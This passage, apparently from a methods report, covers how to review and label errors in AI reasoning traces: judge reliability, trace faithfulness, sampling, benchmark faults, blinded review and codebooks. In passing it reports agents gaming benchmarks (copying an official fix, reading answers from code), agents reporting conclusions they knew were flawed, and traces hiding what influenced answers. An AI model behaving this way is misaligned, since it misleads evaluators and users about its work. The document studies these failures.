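The published examples suggest that the judge did not always follow it. In one case, a 70-year-old man had a dark lump on his ankle that was really a relapsed lymphoma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suspected Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer linked to weakened immunity, and the judge recorded anchoring. Its explanation relies on the fact that the patient "is actually HIV-negative" and was taking his medicines because of an earlier transplant, although the test withheld the detailed treatment history until the third round. (The judge also made a fairer criticism, that the model should have known those medicines are standard after chemotherapy or a transplant.)

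Two other models made the same wrong diagnosis in the same round. The appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 under premature closure and Kimi K2 Thinking under availability bias, but the judge described all three as anchoring on Kaposi sarcoma. Their traces differed, so three different labels could in principle be right. But the judge's explanation for Kimi mentions only the colour of the lump and one of the medicines, and neither is evidence that the diagnosis came to mind too easily.

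In a case of bone-marrow cancer, the judge gave MiniMax M2.5 the label "search satisficing" because the model had not followed up abnormal marrow findings, but also noted that faults in the test's interface had kept the model from retrieving them. One of the three examples of confirmation bias is a trace in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandons its first diagnosis because a genetic test contradicts it.

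We cannot estimate from these examples how many of the 93 labels are doubtful. They come from a small selection. A script picked it partly for the quality of the explanations, and the researchers then reviewed it, so if anything we expect the examples to be clearer than average.

The error labels were checked only lightly. One author reviewed a random sample of 50 evaluations, mainly to verify separate scores for the quality of the reasoning. Since fewer than 9% of evaluations had any error label, a sample of that size would contain about four that did. The reported kappa of 0.804 measures agreement between a haematologist and a different judge, a panel of GPT-5 Mini models that marked the diagnoses and treatment plans, so it is not evidence about the error labels. The paper is also inconsistent about its categories. It reports that process errors outnumbered cognitive biases, yet its three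 most common labels (search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring) are all biases by its own definitions.

OncoRounds also measures the share of the available information that a model requested, which requires far less inference. Across the 32 models, this share correlated with overall accuracy at 0.69. It fell from about 57% in the first two rounds to 26% in the last, when the genetic results became available. Another team could recount the share from the logs, but would have to trust or repeat the step in which a model matched each request to an item on the list.

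The correlation does not establish that requesting more results would have made the models more accurate, since better models may both request more results and answer more accurately. A model's low share of requested results also has several possible explanations, including a faulty interface. The label "requested one of the four available results" is accurate whichever explanation is right, but "search satisficing" assumes one of them.

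### Whether the trace produced the answer

Even a perfect reading of a trace may not reveal how a model arrived at its answer. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that are part of the model's computation from those that rationalise the answer afterwards. A reviewer who has only the text may not be able to tell the two apart.

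Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. Santano reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such tests in 2025 and found that the traces mentioned the hints in fewer than 20% of the cases where reasoning models had used them. In the other cases, a reviewer looking for the cause of the answer would be reading a trace that omits something that influenced it.

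In the first of three tests of medical reasoning, Xu and colleagues changed a meaningful detail in a question, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, for example, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form. Across the 11 models whose traces they had, 72.9% of such edits were not mentioned in the trace and did not change the answer. Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable, because the original answer remained defensible for nearly all of the edited questions the clinicians reviewed, but failing to mention the edit in the trace is harder to justify.

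They then shortened or altered the traces and had the models continue from the damaged versions. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the 14 models. Finally, they had nine models answer without writing any reasoning first, and the typical model did about as well.

Most of these models were small, and the questions were multiple choice, which a model can often answer without intermediate reasoning. The 72.9% is therefore a poor guide to a current agent that needs fifty steps to repair a program. An agent's tool calls are also more reliable evidence than its commentary, because the log records that the agent made each call, whatever its reason.

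Reviewers often cannot see the full trace. Anthropic tells developers that the visible reasoning is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models return no reasoning text by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* guide also describes the visible thoughts as summaries. Santano got no trace from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under the default settings, and found that other settings would have provided only a summary.

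Labelling omissions is especially risky when the trace is a summary, because the model may have taken a step that the summary leaves out. On one multiple-choice test, Santano's judge called 26% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces inconsistent with the answer, the highest rate in the study. The most common reason was that the reasoning was too thin to have produced the answer. Santano had only summaries from this model, so summarising may have made the reasoning look thin. Braitsch and colleagues excluded most models with summarised traces but counted Claude's as full, although according to Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, developers receive summaries for Claude 4 models. Some of the traces behind the 93 errors may therefore have been summaries too.

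### When a causal label is justified

Labels on traces can still be useful, because they can describe the text without claiming anything about what produced the answer. Santano distinguishes consistency between the answer and the written reasoning, which is visible in the transcript, from faithfulness, which takes an experiment to establish. Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, but they add that such a trace may still help a reader check the answer. An explanation that contradicts itself is a problem for a clinician who relies on it, regardless of what the model computed.

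Describing the text also preserves differences that don't show up in the outcome. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* notes that two models can write identical unfaithful summaries after entirely different reasoning, so its judge labelled only the reasoning. In the pencil case, "wrote that the ruined box must not count, then counted it" is true of the text even if that remark had no influence on the 240. But that description doesn't establish that training the model to keep track of conditions would fix the error.

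Testing a suspected cause requires changing it and running the task again. Ma and colleagues edit the suspected message or plan, keep everything before it, and let the agents continue from there. A successful run supports the hypothesis, while a run that fails even though the agents carried out the edit refutes it. The method confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses, depending on the tasks, and left the rest unresolved.

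If a model succeeds on a single rerun after one of its actions is changed, that is weak evidence that the change made the difference, because models vary from run to run and the rerun might have succeeded anyway. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) controls for this by comparing each changed action with a rerun of the original one, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

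A codebook can limit causal labels to cases where someone has changed the suspected cause, kept everything else the same, and found over repeated runs that the failure disappears clearly more often than in unchanged reruns. Until then, reviewers use the main label to describe the visible error and record the suspected cause in a separate field as a hypothesis.

The change also has to test the cause that the label names. Replacing 12 with 11 in the pencil trace would probably produce the right answer, but that would only confirm that the step mattered, not explain why the model wrote 12. To justify "anchoring" in the Kaposi sarcoma case, an evaluator could move the medicines to the end of the case and see whether the model suggests lymphoma more often. Even a clear result would identify one cause, not necessarily the only one, since Ma and colleagues found that any of several edits could make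 the same failed task succeed.

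## Selecting cases and controlling what reviewers know

After deciding what to label, a team has to choose which traces to read, because it can rarely read them all. An agent can now use 100 million to 1 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, on a single task (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*).

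### How many traces to read

To estimate how common a category is, a team needs a random sample, in which every trace has the same chance of selection. Traces that someone saved because they looked strange can help the team write a codebook, but the team can't use them to estimate how common each category is.

The size of the sample depends on the rarest category that the team wants to see. If a share *p* of all traces belongs to a category, the chance that a random trace does not belong to it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* traces does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the category at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

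n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a category that applies to 2% of traces, the result is 148.3, so the team needs 149 traces. A 5% category needs 59 and a 1% category needs 299.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise the category every time it appears. If they catch it only 80% of the time, *p* falls from 2% to 1.6% and the team needs 186 traces. Mohl and colleagues also allow for missed cases when they calculate how many transcripts must be checked, with no flaw found, to rule out one that affects 5% or more of them. They estimate about 75 for people who catch 80% of cases and about 120 for an automated check that catches half. The formula also assumes that the traces are independent. Ten attempts at one problem often fail in the same way, so 149 attempts at 15 problems provide much less evidence than attempts at 149 different problems.

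Seeing a category once is not enough to estimate its rate. A sample of 149 would contain about three examples of a 2% category, and three examples are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 200 transcripts to estimate a rate below 10% to within five percentage points.

Random sampling is a slow way to collect rare failures. A *stratified* sample divides the traces into groups and draws a set number from each, so the team can take more from the groups where it expects to find the failure. Mohl and colleagues were looking for rare runs affected by flaws in the test. They grouped transcripts by benchmark and by whether a *scanner* had flagged them. A scanner is a language model instructed to look for one type of flaw. The team aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark.

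A sample like this has a much higher share of flawed traces than the full collection, so the team has to weight the results to estimate the true rate. Each reviewed trace counts for the number of traces in its group divided by the number reviewed from that group. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 traces for dropped conditions. Reviewers read 50 of the flagged traces and find the error in 30, then read 50 of the 900 unflagged traces and find it in one. The error appears in 31% of the reviewed traces, but each flagged trace they read represents two traces and each unflagged one represents 18, so the estimate for the full collection is 60 + 18 = 78 traces, or 7.8%.

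The one unflagged trace in which reviewers found an error accounts for almost a quarter of that estimate. If they had found no such trace, the estimate would be 6%, and if they had found two, it would be 9.6%. It is therefore worth reading more of the unflagged traces, the largest group, than their low yield seems to justify.

### Why successes belong in the sample

Without successful traces, a team can't tell whether a category has anything to do with failure, as the results on anchoring from Crowley and colleagues showed. Successes are also worth reading because some are undeserved. One task in CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, required the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. Mohl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 took the labels from the plotting code without running the programs. In a task from SWE-bench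 Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments. Shortcuts like these tend to end in a pass, so a team that reads only failures will miss most of them.

Including successful traces also makes it possible to hide the outcome from reviewers. If reviewers know that every trace failed, removing the scores hides nothing. With a roughly even mix, the proportion of failures doesn't help them guess. Where possible, the successes should come from the same problems as the failures, since otherwise the two groups may differ mainly in how hard the problems were. An even mix is a stratified sample, so the team again needs weights to estimate rates.

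### Ruling out faults in the test

Faulty tests also occur outside the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, in which agents operated websites, office systems or desktop software. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each judged every run from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's.

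Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong, or 15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs, the *grader* (the program or model that marks the result) rejected work that satisfied the task. In one of these, an agent correctly listed the five books the task required but was still marked as failing. The other seven wrong verdicts came from tasks that were impossible as released. One required the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data, and others were blocked by search engines that no longer worked or tests designed to keep out bots. Five more runs remained unclear.

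The rate ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to five of 23 on both WebArena and AssistantBench. Dong and colleagues had fixed the number of runs from each benchmark in advance, so the 15.3% applies to their mix of benchmarks and not to computer-use tests in general. The rate also depends on the judge. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, one model judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong.

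The same audit also tested the effect of leaving screenshots out of the record. Without them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so the missing evidence made the agents look more at fault than they were.

On difficult questions, the share of false failures can be much higher. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had physics PhD students review 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that four benchmarks had rejected. In 143 cases the question or the answer key was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The model was at fault in only 12. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave it in the equivalent form √6P/18. One answer key had the right algebra but got the final arithmetic wrong, giving −√2 instead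 of 2 − √2. One question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data.

These proportions would be misleading if applied to ordinary failures. On two of the four benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions that the model had failed on all five attempts, and a question that a strong model fails five times is unusually likely to be faulty. The count of 12 is also less certain than it looks. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on 140, and a third reviewer settled the rest. In 22 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer had blamed the model and the other the question, the key or the grader. Even so, most of the 250 rejections were not evidence of bad reasoning.

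Experts' own solutions can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from working theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. Rechecking with the experts revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and once the experts corrected them, the model's answers were right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A later automated check also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so the answer key now accepts the alternatives that appeared in the runs.

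If reviewers had received those traces with the original answer key, they would have looked for a mistake in a correct derivation, and some might well have reported one that wasn't there. This risk grows as models improve, because when models make fewer errors, flaws in the test cause a larger share of the recorded failures.

Scanners can help find such faults, but Mohl and colleagues' results suggest that their flags need checking. They built scanners for four flaws: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts and compared the scanners' results with people's ratings of 742 others. The version that used GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 93% of the cases open to guessing, but only 25% of those with unclear answer formats. It caught 74% of the cases with broken tools, but only 16% of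 its flags for that flaw were correct. Many commands fail in ordinary runs, and the scanner often lacked the context needed to tell which failures mattered. CORE-Bench, for example, leaves out software packages on purpose because installing them is part of the task.

The scanners may also look better in this comparison than they are, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output while rating the test transcripts. The reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so the 74% could be anything from 42% to 100%.

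Before anyone labels reasoning, a team can make four checks on each sampled problem:

- **Answer key.** An expert solves the problem without seeing the key, or at least does so whenever several strong models agree on a different answer.
- **Tools.** Someone searches the trace for error messages and tries the task in the same environment to confirm that it is possible.
- **Record.** The trace contains every tool response, every screenshot and the final answer. The team compares the text with the source, including any translation, since a missing clause was enough to mislead the judge in Beesetty's study.
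- **Grader.** Someone submits correct answers in other forms, and a few wrong ones, to see what the grader accepts.

The people who make these checks learn the outcomes, so they should not label the same traces. A team should also draw extra cases, because some recorded failures may not be genuine. Dong and colleagues were left with 122 genuine failures out of 150. At that rate, a team would need about 184 recorded failures to end up with 149 genuine ones.

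### A blinded review in two passes

Physicians named about twice as many biases when an account ended in a wrong diagnosis, and telling people to ignore an outcome is a weak remedy. The more dependable approach is to withhold the outcome until reviewers have recorded a first opinion. One way to organise this is as follows:

1. A coordinator who will not label anything mixes successful and failed traces, puts them in random order, and removes scores, model names and earlier comments.
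2. Each reviewer reads alone and marks every doubtful step, quoting the text and rating how strong the evidence is. The reviewer also estimates how likely the final answer is to be correct.
3. The coordinator locks these first-pass marks so that nobody can edit them.
4. The reviewer then receives the outcome, the answer key and any reference solution.
5. The reviewer may add, withdraw or change marks, but does so on a second form and gives a reason for each change.
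6. Only when every reviewer has finished both passes do they see each other's work.

The first-pass trace should include the model's final answer, but not the verdict on whether that answer is correct. Without the end of the pencil trace, for example, a reviewer could not tell whether the model subtracted the ruined pencils. Some errors occur only in the last line. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem on which the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

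Hiding the verdict works poorly on easy problems, because any reviewer can see that 240 is wrong. It works better on problems where reviewers can't quickly tell whether the answer is right. The team can check whether hiding the verdict worked by asking reviewers in step 2 to estimate the chance of success. If the estimates are nearly always right, the reviewers effectively knew the verdict.

Model names are worth hiding because a source's reputation can affect reviewers' judgements without their mentioning it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that model judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers labelled as a language model's lowest, but rarely acknowledged the labels in their explanations. Human reviewers may have similar preferences about well-known models. Removing a name is easy, but the coordinator also needs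 to search the trace for places where the model identifies itself.

Seeing earlier opinions can also bias reviewers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how model judges respond to earlier scores. The study tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning with one model on one task, and neither reduced the anchoring effect. Audits differ in how well they guard against this bias. Dong and colleagues hid all other labels from both groups of reviewers, whereas Ansari and colleagues gave their students an AI-written preliminary review of each case. Two students may therefore have agreed because both followed the same preliminary review.

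### When experts need the solution

The obvious objection to a blind first pass is that experts often cannot find an error without a reference solution. A wrong sign on page six of a derivation can look reasonable. Reviewers could each solve the problem first, but this can take up to a day for physics like that in *TheoPhysEval*, and few people are qualified to try.

Ansari and colleagues used a compromise for two benchmarks of advanced physics, asking reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. An outline takes much less time than a full solution and still gives the reviewer some basis for doubting the reference. This matters because the reference is often the part that is wrong. In the same study, the question or the answer key was at fault in 86 of the 98 rejected answers from the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*.

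The second pass answers the rest of the objection, because reviewers get the solution before they finish. The marks they add then include both errors they could not have found earlier and faults they see only because they know the ending. To separate the two, the team can ask whether someone else could confirm the mark without knowing the outcome. A marked sign error can stand, because it is an error however the reviewer noticed it. A mark such as "should have considered another method" depends on how promising that method looked at the time, which people misjudge in hindsight. If a mark of that kind appears only after disclosure, the team should report it separately or ask a new reviewer who does not know the outcome to judge that step.

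The team can also count the marks that reviewers add or withdraw after learning how each trace ended. If reviewers add marks mostly to failed traces and withdraw them mostly from successful ones, hindsight may explain part of the change, although some change is expected because failed traces do contain more errors. The team can better estimate the effect of hindsight by giving a few traces whose outcomes are hard to guess to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and telling only one group the outcomes.

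### Whether model judges shift too

A team can hide an outcome completely from a model judge by leaving it out of the prompt. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how much the outcome would change the model's judgments. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested several models with a version of Fischhoff's experiment. The models read 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes, and estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate runs, they were told that one outcome had happened and then estimated how likely it had seemed beforehand.

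When the prompt also told the models to set the outcome aside, their estimates did not rise, and in the four model settings that Jhang tested formally, they fell slightly. Dropping that instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting. Both increases are below the five points that Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The models answered both versions of the question after learning the outcome, so the increases do not establish that they ended up above their original estimates. On this evidence, the instruction helped these models more than it helped Fischhoff's students. But estimating the odds of a simple event is a very different task from reviewing fifty steps of reasoning.

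An experiment closer to trace review found a much larger effect. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave model judges the full records of agents' runs, along with tools to check the results. They then added one false sentence claiming that a domain expert had already judged the run a failure or a success. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still marked the run as a failure. False claims of failure misled the judges more than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks.

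Brown and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check failed runs against a list of error categories, which is very close to applying a failure taxonomy. The model marked more categories as present when it was given a note asserting that the errors were there, especially if the note was confidently worded and came from an expert. The note had much less effect when it was worded only as a request to check for the errors.

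The experiment suggests that a judge with access to the evidence may not rely on it alone. It does not measure how much an accurate outcome distorts labels, because a false claim from an expert differs from a true test result, and a judge that knows a run failed has good reason to look harder for errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of the judge's own mistakes that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

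It is safest to run a model judge in two passes as well, leaving the outcome out of the first prompt. A team can measure how including the outcome affects labels in its own categories by having the judge label the same traces several times with the outcome and several times without it. The repetition is needed because labels also vary between identical runs.

### What goes into a review packet

For the first pass, each reviewer receives:

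- a case number that reveals nothing about the model, the date or the score
- the problem exactly as the model received it, with all attachments and a list of the tools it could use
- the complete trace with numbered steps, including tool responses, screenshots and the final answer, and a note wherever the text is a summary or something is missing
- background on what the test intends, such as software that is missing on purpose
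- the current codebook
- a form for each doubtful step, with space for the quotation, the label, the strength of the evidence and the reason for any "unclear"
- a question about how likely the final answer is to be correct

The coordinator releases the rest after locking the first form:

- the outcome and the grader's output
- the answer key and reference solution, with any corrections from the check of the test
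- a second form for marks that the reviewer adds, withdraws or changes, with reasons

The coordinator keeps the model's name, the sampling group and weight, and the other reviewers' labels until everyone has finished.

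## Writing the codebook from experts' notes

Someone has to write the codebook before reviewers can use the forms in a review packet. A good way to start is to have experts read traces without a list of categories and describe what goes wrong in their own words. Researchers who study interviews and other texts call this *open coding*.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on AI agents that carry out a whole research project, from first idea to written report. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 800 traces from eight agents on 100 tasks. Experts independently read complete traces, including the code, data and logs, and recorded every failure they noticed.

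Open coding can reveal failures that few people would think to put on a list. In one run, an agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent wrote that the neural network was "almost certainly broken" and the finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% result. A model judge later found that agents identified a serious flaw and reported the conclusion anyway in 82.5% of the runs. A list written in advance would probably have included overlooking an error, but perhaps not finding one and ignoring it.

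### From notes to categories

The notes are most useful when they describe what happened and avoid category names. Suppose experts write these five about different traces:

1. States that the ruined box must not count, then multiplies by all 12 boxes.
2. Notes that the customer wants a refundable ticket, then books a non-refundable one.
3. Never mentions the ruined box and answers 240.
4. Leaves out the ruined box, then calculates 11 × 20 as 210.
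5. Sends a correct request to a booking service that is down, then reports that there are no seats.

The next step is to group the notes. Notes 1 and 2 belong together, even though one is about pencils and the other about travel, because in both the model records a condition and then ignores it. Note 3 is harder to place because the model reaches the same wrong answer as in note 1.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, had explicit rules for such decisions. They merged labels that described the same mechanism. They split failures that looked alike if these differed in their cause, in the signs that reveal them, or in the remedy. They also kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or repair in a way that the existing ones did not. By these rules, notes 1 and 3 belong in separate categories, because a reviewer can find the stated condition in one trace but not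 in the other. Note 5 needs a category of its own, since nobody can repair a broken booking service by improving the model. (Splitting by cause needs some care, because a trace often doesn't reveal the cause.)

Each group becomes a candidate category with a draft definition, and the experts read more traces to see what the draft misses. Researchers call the point when new traces add almost no categories *saturation*. Li and colleagues drafted their categories from 397 failures described in published research, then tried them on 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. They added a category only when several GitHub failures shared a mechanism that no existing category covered. After every change, they rechecked the failures they had already labelled so that old and new labels followed the same definitions.

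The number of traces this takes is hard to predict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) credits Orosz and Husain with the common recommendation to begin with at least 100 traces, and notes that nobody has measured whether 100 is the right number. The sampling formula gives a firmer minimum, such as 149 random traces for a category that occurs in 2% of traces. Saturation applies only to the kind of trace the team has been reading, so ten traces from a different product may add several categories even when another hundred from the same product would add none.

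### Starting from an existing list

Open coding comes from *grounded theory*, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. Researchers using it build their categories from the data instead of testing a theory they already hold. *Content analysis*, an older tradition, counts how often categories occur in material such as newspapers. Its categories often come from earlier theory, and independent coders are expected to agree on them. In 2013, Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann published a method for building taxonomies of information systems that works from both data and theory. Researchers first fix the taxonomy's purpose, then alternate between examining cases and reasoning from existing concepts. They stop when they meet conditions set in advance, such as completing a round without adding, merging or splitting any categories.

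AI researchers who want an existing list often use MAST, a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers 14 failure modes in teams of cooperating AI agents, such as ignoring another agent's input and ending a task too early.

Borrowing a list saves time and makes results easier to compare, but it does not guarantee that annotators will agree. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four broad categories. Three annotators with software experience then chose a main category for each failure, and their kappa was 0.62.

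A borrowed list may also lack the failures that matter most in a new setting. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Earlier taxonomies assumed that agents cooperate and so left out misrepresentation and leaks of confidential information. Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 failure modes by open coding more than 2,500 runs. In one, an agent confidently declares a document missing when another agent has it. For instance, an agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided" although it had never contacted the agent that held the report.

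Categories built from scratch can also miss important failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends building categories from one's own traces, but reports that an early attempt left out the failures that dominated the project, even though published taxonomies covered related ones. It is probably safest to draft categories from the traces first and then compare them with published taxonomies, because experts who read a published list first may notice mainly the failures on it.

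### A complete entry

A one-sentence definition is rarely enough. Fei and colleagues define each of their 45 categories in one sentence. One category covers an agent that acknowledges contrary evidence during its analysis but ignores it in its conclusions. Another covers an agent that identifies a severe flaw during its review but doesn't fix it. The agent with the broken neural network described the flaw in its review, which fits the second definition, but Fei and colleagues present the run as an example of the first. Both may apply, since a trace can have several labels, but a newcomer with only these two definitions would have to guess which labels to apply.

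A fuller entry also has rules for what to include and exclude, a clear example, and a *near miss*, meaning a trace that seems to belong in the category but does not. For "dropped condition", it could look like this:

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The trace states one of the problem's conditions, but the final answer does not reflect it. |
| Include | You can quote the line that states the condition, and no later line uses it. |
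| Exclude | The trace never mentions the condition (use "overlooked condition"). The model argues that the condition does not apply (use "misread problem"). The condition is missing from the problem as the model received it (report a fault in the test). |
| Dropped condition or calculation error? | Look for a later line that uses the condition. If there is none, choose "dropped condition". If there is one and its arithmetic is wrong, choose "calculation error". If no line uses the condition and the arithmetic is also wrong, choose both. |
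| Clear example | "The ruined box must not count. 12 × 20 = 240. Answer: 240." |
| Near miss | "The ruined box must not count. 12 − 1 = 11. 11 × 20 = 210. Answer: 210." This is a calculation error, because the model used the condition. |
| Evidence | Quote the line that states the condition, and the line where the model should have used it or the final answer. |

Reviewers can apply the rule for calculation errors using only what is on the page, without guessing at a cause. They also don't need the answer key, so they can use the entry in the blind first pass. The drawback of requiring the model to have stated the condition is that the entry leaves out traces that ignore the condition without mentioning it, but those are the traces where reviewers are most likely to mistake a gap in a summary for a gap in the reasoning.

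The entry still leaves some cases unresolved. Suppose the model writes 240 − 1 = 239, subtracting one box instead of 20 pencils. It has used the condition and done the arithmetic correctly, so neither label fits, and the codebook needs a category for misapplied conditions. Or suppose the model correctly works out 220 and then gives 240 as its answer. The definition covers this trace, but the inclusion rule excludes it because a later line did use the condition. The people who wrote the entry may never notice this conflict, because they already know what they meant.

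### Calibration in three projects

Teams use *calibration rounds* to find these holes. Several reviewers label the same traces independently, compare their labels, and rewrite the parts of the codebook that caused disagreements. MAST, AutoResearchEval and the taxonomy of agentic workflows all used some version of this process, but their final figures come from quite different tests.

| Taxonomy | Who labelled | Cases | Kappa | Were the cases new? |
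|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, 14 categories (Cemri and colleagues) | The three annotators who revised the taxonomy | Three rounds of 5 traces | 0.24, then 0.92, then 0.84 | New in each round, but from the collection behind the taxonomy |
| AutoResearchEval, 45 categories (Fei and colleagues) | Three experts | A sample of 50 traces, five rounds | 0.85 in the last round | Apparently not: the paper describes only one sample |
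| Agentic workflows, 65 categories (Li and colleagues) | The original annotator and a second one who trained on other cases | 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers | 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, later 0.65 (GitHub) and 0.72 (papers) | New to the second annotator, but from the collection behind the taxonomy |

Six experts began MAST by open coding more than 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. Three annotators then tested the draft on five traces and barely agreed. They redefined, split, merged and deleted categories until they reached consensus on every category in all five traces. Cemri and colleagues then switched to new traces to avoid testing the taxonomy on the ones they had used to revise it.

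The reported kappa of 0.88 matches the average of the second and third rounds, which together covered ten traces. With 14 categories, each annotator made only 70 yes-or-no decisions per five traces, so chance could explain some of the change between rounds. In a later version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues extended the study to more systems and reported a kappa of 0.79 for the finished taxonomy on two new systems. That figure is a better guide to how MAST performs on unfamiliar traces.

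Fei and colleagues used a much larger sample, 50 traces chosen to represent the full 800. But if the experts discussed the same 50 traces through five rounds, as the description suggests, they would have known many of the difficult cases by the last round. The experts also agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than on those that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning. Fei and colleagues treat their results for the second kind as less certain.

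Li and colleagues traced the weak agreement in their pilot largely to unclear boundaries between categories. They rewrote the boundary rules and then froze the codebook. Under the new rules, choosing the wrong tool while making a plan was a planning failure, and calling the right tool with badly formed input was an execution failure. One person labelled the full collection, with a language model as an additional reviewer. A second annotator, who had 14 years of experience in computer science, worked without seeing either set of labels. This annotator judged the type of failure, who or what was responsible, the stage at which it arose, and which of the agent's capabilities it involved. Kappa on the last three questions ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

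Li and colleagues' figures are lower than the other two, but they come from the test closest to what an outside team would face. The comparison is rough, because the second annotator also had far more categories to choose from than MAST's annotators did.

### Testing the codebook on newcomers

Reviewers who have spent weeks discussing cases know more than they have written down. Someone may have said in a meeting that a wrong unit counts as a calculation error, and everyone who was there now applies that rule even though nobody added it to the codebook. They will apply it to new traces too, so their agreement on those traces reflects their discussions as well as the codebook.

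The stopping rule can inflate the figure further. Suppose reviewers using a codebook would reach a kappa of 0.70 over very many traces, but small rounds produce anything from 0.55 to 0.85. A team that keeps running rounds until it reaches 0.80 will eventually get there by chance, even if its revisions improve nothing, and will report that round's kappa. Revisions can also raise agreement by removing difficult but important categories.

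Agreement can mean little when annotators reach it through discussion, as they did for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of failures by teams of agents. Three annotators divided the failed traces among themselves, marked the labels they were unsure of, and discussed those traces until all three agreed. They later checked some of one another's other labels. The paper describes the final labels as unanimous. Discussion may well have made the labels more accurate, but the unanimity results from the procedure and cannot predict how often three new annotators would agree if they worked independently.

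To fix this, the team freezes the codebook and gives it to reviewers who did not help write it. They label traces that were not used to build or revise it, ideally including some from another model or set of tasks. Each reviewer works alone, using only the written codebook. The team records any questions without answering them, because each one points to something the codebook should have explained. The team decides on the number of traces beforehand and reports the first result, whatever it is. If the team changes the codebook because of the result, it tests the new version on new traces and, where possible, with new reviewers.

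The sample also needs enough examples of each category. The team can add likely examples of rare categories, as long as it doesn't tell the reviewers which traces it added.

It helps to compare the newcomers' judgments with one another and with those of the codebook's writers. If the newcomers disagree among themselves, the wording is probably ambiguous or the traces lack the necessary information. If they agree with one another but not with the writers, the codebook may be clear but describe something other than what the writers intended. With the "dropped condition" entry, for example, newcomers might all follow the inclusion rule and reject the trace that works out 220 and answers 240, while the writers follow the definition and accept it.

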